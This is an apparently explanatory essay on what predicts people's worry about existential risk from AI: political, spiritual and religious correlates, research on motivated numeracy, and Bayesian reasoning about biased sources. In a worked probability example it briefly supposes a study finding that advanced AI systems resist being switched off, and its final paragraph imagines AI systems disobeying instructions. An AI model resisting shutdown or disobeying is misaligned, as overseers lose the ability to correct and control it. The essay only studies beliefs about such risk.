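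For existential risk, the answers about superintelligence are more useful than the average, because the description mentioned AI gaining the power to shape civilisation, possibly in ways that harm humanity. Travis M. found no notable correlation between conservatism and concern about superintelligence. Similarly, Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between political orientation and fear of the singularity, too weak to distinguish from chance among 159 people.

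The YouGov result is harder to reconcile with these findings. If worry follows a bell curve, the gap between 61% and 44% is about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be a correlation of about 0.2 in a sample made up only of liberals and conservatives. Including moderates would make the correlation somewhat smaller. Wording may explain some of the difference, because YouGov asked about the end of humanity and Clearer Thinking asked about superintelligence, which some people might welcome.

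The year probably matters too. Castelo and Ward's participants answered before the release of ChatGPT, when news about AI was often about driverless cars or medical systems. People may resist those because they prefer familiar ways of doing things. By 2025 people could have been thinking of chatbots, powerful technology companies or disputes over regulation, each of which may appeal to some political groups and repel others. Only a survey that repeated both kinds of question over several years could separate the effects of wording and time.

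### Spirituality, religion and faith in science

In the Clearer Thinking survey, spirituality had a correlation of 0.20 with concern about superintelligence, which remains statistically significant after a strict correction for the many pairs of traits and concerns tested. Spiritual people were also more concerned about autonomous weapons (0.25) and about human relationships with AI companions (0.21), so they may worry more about AI overall, or give higher ratings in general.

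Religiosity had no comparable link with concern about superintelligence. Among Coelho and colleagues' participants, more religious people expected worse consequences from the singularity (a correlation of 0.21), but the link with fear of it was weaker (0.15) and could have been due to chance. Coelho and colleagues' study had so few participants that its results don't contradict those of the first study.

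A much larger study suggests that religion has no single effect. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. Of those who gave an opinion, 57% thought AI was good for humanity and the rest thought it was bad. The researchers sorted everyone into 11 groups by their values and social position, but not their views of AI. In the least favourable group, which was religious and held traditional views on family life, 49% called AI good. But in three other groups with strong religious or traditional values, about 60% did. The most favourable group, at 62%, was secular.

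Group membership explained only 0.7% of the variation in opinion of AI, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08. The best single predictor was a belief that science and technology make the world better, but the strength of this link varied a great deal between groups. A one-standard-deviation increase in this belief went with an increase of about 17 percentage points in favourable views of AI in one secular group, and about 5 points in a traditional one.

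Flanders and Nungsari's question measures people's overall judgment of AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but otherwise expects great benefits might call AI good for humanity, while someone who thinks extinction is impossible might call it bad because of job losses. Faith in science may therefore predict enthusiasm for AI much better than it predicts views of existential risk. People who trust science could even be more alarmed about that risk if they expect researchers to succeed in building very powerful systems.

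### Are these links stronger than those for thinking style?

The table lists the results that come closest to allowing a comparison.

| Trait | Study | What people judged | Size of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirituality | Travis M. | Concern about superintelligence | 0.20 |
| Religiosity | Coelho and colleagues | Fear of the singularity | 0.15 (could be chance) |
| Political orientation | Coelho and colleagues | Fear of the singularity | 0.11 (could be chance) |
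| Social conservatism | Castelo and Ward | Risk of relying on AI in general | 0.08 (could be chance) |
| Five end-of-world beliefs together | StudyFinds | Severity of global risks of five kinds | 0.39 |
| Eleven groups with different values | Flanders and Nungsari | Whether AI is good or bad for humanity | 0.08 |
| Need for cognition | *The Intentional Stance Test-2* | Finding robots disturbing | −0.03 |

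The last column can't be used to rank the traits. Spirituality appears to matter more than need for cognition, but the figure for spirituality concerns superintelligence and the figure for need for cognition concerns present-day robots. Several beliefs together will also nearly always predict more than a single trait. In the British and Arab comparison, for example, personality, sense of control and self-rated skill with AI together explained 31% and 47% of the variation in people's views. People who like AI probably use it more and become more skilled as a result, so part of this predictive power may come from liking AI in the first place.

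In the fairest comparison so far, Rahman and colleagues found that neuroticism was associated with fear of AI, and need for cognition with acceptance of it. Personality and thinking style may therefore predict different attitudes, in which case neither is the better predictor overall. But they did not ask about extinction.

A direct test would need more people than most of these surveys had. Suppose the true correlation with worry about extinction is 0.2 for neuroticism and 0.1 for cognitive reflection, and the two traits are unrelated. Researchers would need about 1,500 people for an 80% chance of showing that neuroticism is the stronger predictor. With 400 people, the chance would be about 30%.

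The small size of these links also limits how much the traits can distort research on thinking style. If spirituality correlates with worry at 0.20, and its correlation with reflection were −0.3, this would create a false correlation of only −0.06 between reflection and worry. A real correlation of 0.2 between reflection and worry would still be easy to see, but one of 0.1 would shrink to 0.04, too small for most surveys to detect. Several traits that all biased the correlation in the same direction could distort it more, so a study of thinking style should also measure at least neuroticism, spirituality and gender.

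## Does evidence of bias show which side is wrong about AI risk?

Evidence that someone is biased about AI risk is a reason to give their opinion less weight, but not to believe the opposite. The research on bias is also less clear than people often assume, and the best-known experiments were about guns and climate change, not AI.

A popular claim is that clever people are the best at arguing away the danger from AI, because they can find a flaw in any warning they don't want to hear. Sceptics could equally say that only clever people can talk themselves into such an elaborate fear. Both claims assume that intelligence makes bias worse. The main evidence for that assumption comes from Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues.

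### Clever people and unwelcome numbers

Kahan attributes many stubborn disputes about facts to identity-protective cognition, which means interpreting evidence to fit the prevailing view in one's own group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) point out in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that this can make sense for an individual. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but someone who disagrees with their group can lose the trust of friends, or even work.

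People who are highly numerate, meaning able and inclined to reason with numbers, face the same pressure and are better able to defend their group's view. Kahan and colleagues therefore expected political opponents to disagree most when they were highly numerate, an effect they call motivated numeracy.

In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a numeracy test, which included reflection puzzles, and then a table of made-up results. Some people saw results for a skin cream and others for a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The example of the gun problem here is from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, with the solution added in the last column.

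| | Crime went up | Crime went down | Share where crime went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime went up in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so these invented figures favour gun control. But people who compare 223, the biggest number in the table, only with 75 or only with 107 conclude that gun control increased crime. Kahan and colleagues chose the figures so that either shortcut would mislead. For some participants they swapped the column headings, so that the correct answer counted against gun control.

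59% of participants got their problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% solved the skin cream problem but only 57% solved the gun problem. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the gun problem right when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people used their skill selectively. They checked a first impression and found the mistake if it was unwelcome, but accepted it if it was welcome. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) objects that this mechanism involves motivation to reason, but not motivated reasoning. People who check only unwelcome answers can do so without distorting anything, although they will still end up with more mistakes on one side.

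Even taken at face value, the result is imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points. Kahan and colleagues also say the effect should be rare, because very few factual questions become symbols of group loyalty. Americans don't divide along political lines over whether antibiotics work, for example.

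AI risk may not be such a symbol either, at least for political parties, since conservatism had no notable link with concern about superintelligence in the Clearer Thinking survey. It could still be one in smaller groups, such as some AI safety organisations and university departments, where a person's view of extinction risk may well affect whether colleagues take them seriously.

### What happened when others repeated the experiment

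Other researchers have mostly failed to find motivated numeracy. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list one independent team that replicated the finding in Australia, six studies that did not find it, and three with mixed results. They class a 2021 replication by Persson and colleagues as mixed, though other researchers have described it as a failure. Persson and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to a plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

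Kahan and his co-authors replied that the failures might come from small samples that didn't represent ordinary Americans. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's website, also asks whether one early failure was a convincing replication.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed a preregistered study to answer the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. Each person solved a problem that used the original numbers but was about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

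People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. But numeracy helped just as much when the correct answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control alone, a welcome answer raised accuracy more among less numerate people (19 points) than among more numerate people (2 points), although this difference could be due to chance.

Political bias therefore seems to affect this task, but there is no good evidence that it is worse in numerate people. Research on climate change fits this fairly well. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports that people judged made-up studies in line with their attitudes, and that need for cognition made no difference. More numerate people were better at telling the results apart, but the data were inconclusive on whether numeracy affected how much people favoured their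 own side.

Tables of numbers are a narrow test, since much of the debate about AI risk consists of verbal arguments. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen, 2024) asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 bad arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. One was that the world shouldn't use more nuclear power because splitting atoms by force is unnatural. On a scale from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified), people gave an average of 2.63 to bad arguments for their own view and 1.98 to bad arguments against it.

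Marin and colleagues combined reflection, actively open-minded thinking, scientific reasoning and low trust in intuition into one score. People with high scores were less likely to accept bad arguments in general. The link was stronger for arguments on their own side (a correlation of −0.39) than for arguments on the other side (−0.11), which is the opposite of what the popular claim predicts.

Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, was an exception. After Marin and colleagues controlled for the other measures, people who scored higher on it were better at rejecting bad arguments against their own view, but no better at rejecting bad arguments for it. The effect was small, but enjoying thinking may protect people less against bias than being willing to revise their views does.

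### Reflective people and accepted science

If clever people mainly used their intelligence to defend their group, reflective Democrats and Republicans should disagree more than less reflective ones on many scientific questions. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres tested this in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* on 17 controversial subjects, including vaccines, nuclear power and evolution, in samples of 691 and 1,018 Americans. To measure cognitive sophistication, they combined reflection puzzles, a scale of actively open-minded thinking, and a test of whether people find random nonsense sentences profound.

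Two parties, two samples and 17 subjects gave 68 correlations. In 40 of them, people with higher scores were more likely to accept the scientific position, in 22 there was no reliable link, and in 6 they were less likely to accept it. For instance, higher scorers in both parties were more likely to accept that vaccines and genetically modified food are safe.

The two parties showed opposite patterns on only three subjects (global warming, evolution and the big bang), and only in the larger sample. In that sample, the correlation for global warming was 0.40 among Democrats and −0.16 among Republicans. Researchers who study only such subjects could easily conclude that intelligence usually divides people.

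Even on climate change, it isn't clear that political loyalty causes the division. In two further experiments, with 808 and 911 people, Pennycook and colleagues told half the participants to view climate arguments "through a political lens". If reflective people use their ability to serve their party, this instruction should have divided them the most. In the second experiment, it made less reflective people more divided but, if anything, made reflective people less divided. The first experiment showed a weaker trend in the same direction.

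Knowing which side is more reflective would not settle the debate about AI risk. In these findings, reflective people more often accept what scientists have established, so their opinion could be some evidence. But they can look up the answer on vaccines, while there is no established answer on AI. Nobody could run the same study on existential risk from AI either, because the method scores people against an accepted answer.

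None of the research on motivated numeracy, bad arguments or science beliefs was about AI risk. Meikle's experiments on unwelcome forecasts came closer, but they included no questions about extinction.

### How unbiased people can judge the same evidence differently

People who seem biased may also simply have started with different beliefs. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the usual experiments often fail to show that political motives cause people's judgements. An experimenter who changes a result from welcome to unwelcome usually also changes it from expected to surprising, and it is reasonable to examine surprising results more carefully.

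Suppose a study reports that advanced AI systems resist being switched off. Two readers agree that such studies have an 80% chance of being sound and a 20% chance of being flawed, and that a flawed study is equally likely to report either result. Before reading it, a worried reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the systems resist, and a sceptical reader thinks there is a 10% chance. After seeing the result, the worried reader should put the chance that the study is flawed at

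(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 12%,

and the sceptical reader at

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%.

The sceptical reader now thinks the study is probably flawed. Both readers have followed the rules of probability, although the worried reader may see the sceptic's conclusion as denial. The sceptic has also changed their mind a great deal, because their estimate of the probability that the systems resist should rise from 10% to 50%.

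People sometimes criticise evidence and still learn from it. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking coffee to a disease. They thought less of the research than other people did, but they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A sceptic who criticises a paper on AI risk may likewise be more worried after reading it.

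To find out who is biased, researchers need to know what an unbiased person would conclude. Tappin and colleagues could calculate this in a study that asked 501 Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew was right two times out of three, and later they rated the statements again. Someone who starts at 80% and sees "false" should drop to 67%, and someone who starts at 20% should drop to 11%, so two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and still be far apart.

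In this study and a second one, more reflective people ended up closer to the correct figures, and there was little evidence that they favoured their own party more. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan also accepts that researchers must separate motivated reasoning from an honest search for truth, and proposes an experimental design for doing so.

Doing this for AI risk would be much harder. Nobody knows how often arguments about superintelligence are right, so nobody can calculate how much a reasonable person should change their estimate after hearing one. The forecasters who barely changed their estimates in eight weeks of debate may have been stubborn, or they may have had good reason to find the arguments weak.

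### Motives on both sides

People have many possible motives for dismissing the risk. An AI researcher may not want to believe that their life's work is dangerous, and an investor may fear regulation. A famous scientist who has always said that machines can't think has a reputation to protect. Most people would also find it comforting to believe there was no danger.

People who believe AI threatens humanity also have motives for believing it. Someone who thinks humanity's survival depends on the next few years may feel that their own life matters more. They may have friends who share the belief, and their work on AI safety may depend on money from worried donors. An author can sell more books by predicting catastrophe than a modest rise in accidents.

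Critics often suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem powerful, which could attract investors. A company might also welcome strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But the same warnings can frighten customers and lead governments to restrict what the company does. It is hard to say whether the warnings help or hurt a company overall, and until someone works that out, self-interest can't explain much about why companies make them.

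Motives can also come after beliefs. A person who becomes convinced of the danger may take a job in AI safety, and an engineer who thinks AI is safe may join a company that builds it. Their salaries would then match their opinions without having influenced them. To test for influence, researchers could ask people about the risk before and after they change jobs or sell their shares. If AI researchers became more worried as soon as they no longer had a financial interest in the field, that would be some evidence that the interest had influenced their views.

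### When a company's staff expect more than the public

Even an obvious motive is hard to separate from other causes. Suppose a survey found that 90% of an AI company's staff, but only 40% of the public, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

The staff might simply know more, since they would work with AI all day and some of them would see systems before the public did. Asking both groups what AI can already do would help to check this. If they agreed, the gap couldn't come mainly from the public underrating present systems. Any extra knowledge behind the gap would then probably be about how fast AI was improving.

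Selection could also explain the gap. People who expect AI to make great discoveries are more likely to apply to an AI company. If that were the only cause, they would have to be

(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.4 / 0.6) = 13.5

times as likely as everyone else to end up on the staff. That sounds like a lot, but it isn't absurd for a company whose work would hold little appeal for someone who thought AI was about to stall. Enthusiastic employees might also be more likely to answer the survey.

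Employees of AI companies also have motives to believe that AI will be powerful. Those who own shares in their company could become rich if they are right, and most people like to think their work is important.

Researchers could partly separate these explanations by surveying new employees on the day they accept the job, which would show how much of the gap existed before they had inside knowledge. They could also compare employees who own shares but have no technical role, such as lawyers, with outside specialists who test the company's systems and own no shares. If the outside testers agreed with the technical staff and the lawyers didn't, knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

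A survey about AI's abilities wouldn't show how dangerous the staff thought AI was. Some who expected a Nobel-level discovery might fear what else such a system could do, and others might look forward to new medicines. But the prediction would come true or fail by 2030, and if it came true, the staff would have been right even if they had all believed it because they owned shares.

### From a biased source to a false belief

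People who accuse the other side of bias often argue roughly like this:

1. They have a motive for their belief.
2. The motive influenced them.
3. They would believe it whether or not it was true.
4. So it is probably false.

A motive is usually easy to find, but finding one doesn't show that it influenced anyone's opinion. An engineer with AI shares may have formed their opinion years before buying them. Even if a motive did influence someone, the facts may still have affected what they believed. Stagnaro and colleagues' participants were biased, but the correct answer still affected what many of them said.

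The conclusion doesn't follow even if the three premises are true. Ten children at a piano competition might each have a parent in the audience who is certain that their child played best. All ten parents would have thought so however the children had played. If one child did play best, one of those parents is right. A stranger should give each child a one in ten chance of having played best, both before and after hearing the parents' opinions.

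Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. But if someone would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is not evidence for it. If a person dismissed AI risk only because a famous scientist did, and then learned that the scientist would have dismissed it whether or not it was real, they should go back to their earlier estimate.

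### How much a biased opinion is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, in the sense that AI will cause an existential catastrophe unless people act. A biased sceptic would dismiss the risk 80% of the time if it were real and 90% of the time if it weren't. After hearing the sceptic dismiss it, the listener should put the chance at

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 9%.

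The dismissal has hardly changed the listener's estimate. A more careful sceptic might dismiss the risk only 20% of the time if it were real, but 90% of the time if it weren't. A dismissal from that person should lower the estimate to about 2.4%. If the listener then learned that the sceptic was in fact the biased kind, the estimate should rise to 9%, but not above the original 10%, because the discovery only removes a reason for reassurance.

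A sceptic's dismissal of AI risk is evidence of danger only if the sceptic would be more likely to dismiss the risk if it were real than if it weren't. Some critics may be assuming this when they say that people deny AI risk because they sense how serious it is. A real danger might produce stronger denial, but it would presumably also produce better evidence, which should make some people less likely to deny it. Anyone who makes this argument needs to show that the first effect is larger.

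A biased person's opinion is much stronger evidence when it goes against the bias. The biased sceptic would decline to dismiss the risk 20% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. If the sceptic did decline to dismiss it, the listener's estimate should rise from 10% to about 18%. For the same reason, a safety campaigner who says that a particular danger is exaggerated deserves more attention than an AI investor who says so.

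Opinions that are each weak evidence can also add up. If ten biased sceptics independently dismissed the risk, the listener's estimate should fall from 10% to about 3.3%. But if nine of them were repeating the tenth, it should fall only to 9%. People in the same profession often read the same authors and talk to one another, so the number of experts on each side can be a poor guide to how much evidence they provide.

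### Opinions and arguments

Bias should affect how far we trust what people tell us, but it matters much less for arguments we can check. If an employee of an AI company points out a mistake in a calculation about AI risk, the employee's salary has no bearing on whether the calculation is wrong. The same reasoning applies when a campaigner points out a flaw in a company's safety test.

Arguments about AI risk usually depend partly on trust, so it is reasonable to ask what the speaker has to gain. A company may describe how a model behaved in a test that nobody outside the company has seen. A forecaster may give one step in a chain of events a 70% chance, and readers can check how the probabilities were multiplied but not the judgement behind the 70%. People with little time or technical training may have to take almost everything on trust.

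A biased speaker can also mislead people with sound arguments by leaving out the sound arguments on the other side. Checking each argument won't reveal the omission. People can discover it by finding out what the speaker's best-informed opponents say, which is more useful than learning about the speaker's motives.

### Accusing only one side

People who look for bias only in their opponents can change their estimate of the risk a lot without learning anything about AI. Suppose the listener, still starting from 10%, hears one sceptic dismiss the risk and one believer warn of it. A careful believer would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. A biased believer would also warn 90% of the time if it were real, but 80% of the time if it weren't. The table shows what the listener's estimate should be afterwards, depending on whom they consider biased.

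| Whom the listener considers biased | Estimate after hearing both |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Only the sceptic | 31% |
| Only the believer | 2.7% |
| Both | 10% |

Suppose both speakers are biased, but one listener notices only the sceptic's bias and another notices only the believer's. The first listener will think the danger is more than ten times as likely as the second does, although both heard the same two people. An article that explains why sceptics are in denial, or why believers have joined a kind of religion, can skew its readers' estimates in the same way even if everything in it is true.

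One side may be more biased than the other, because it has stronger motives or is worse at resisting them, and its opinions should then count for less. To find out, researchers would have to give believers and sceptics the same test. They could adapt the gun-control problem, using made-up results on whether a safety method stops AI systems from disobeying instructions, and count how often each side misread results it didn't like. Nobody seems to have done this. If sceptics made twice as many mistakes as believers, that would be a good reason to rely less on sceptics' summaries of the research, but it wouldn't show what real AI systems will do, because the safety method in the problem would be imaginary.
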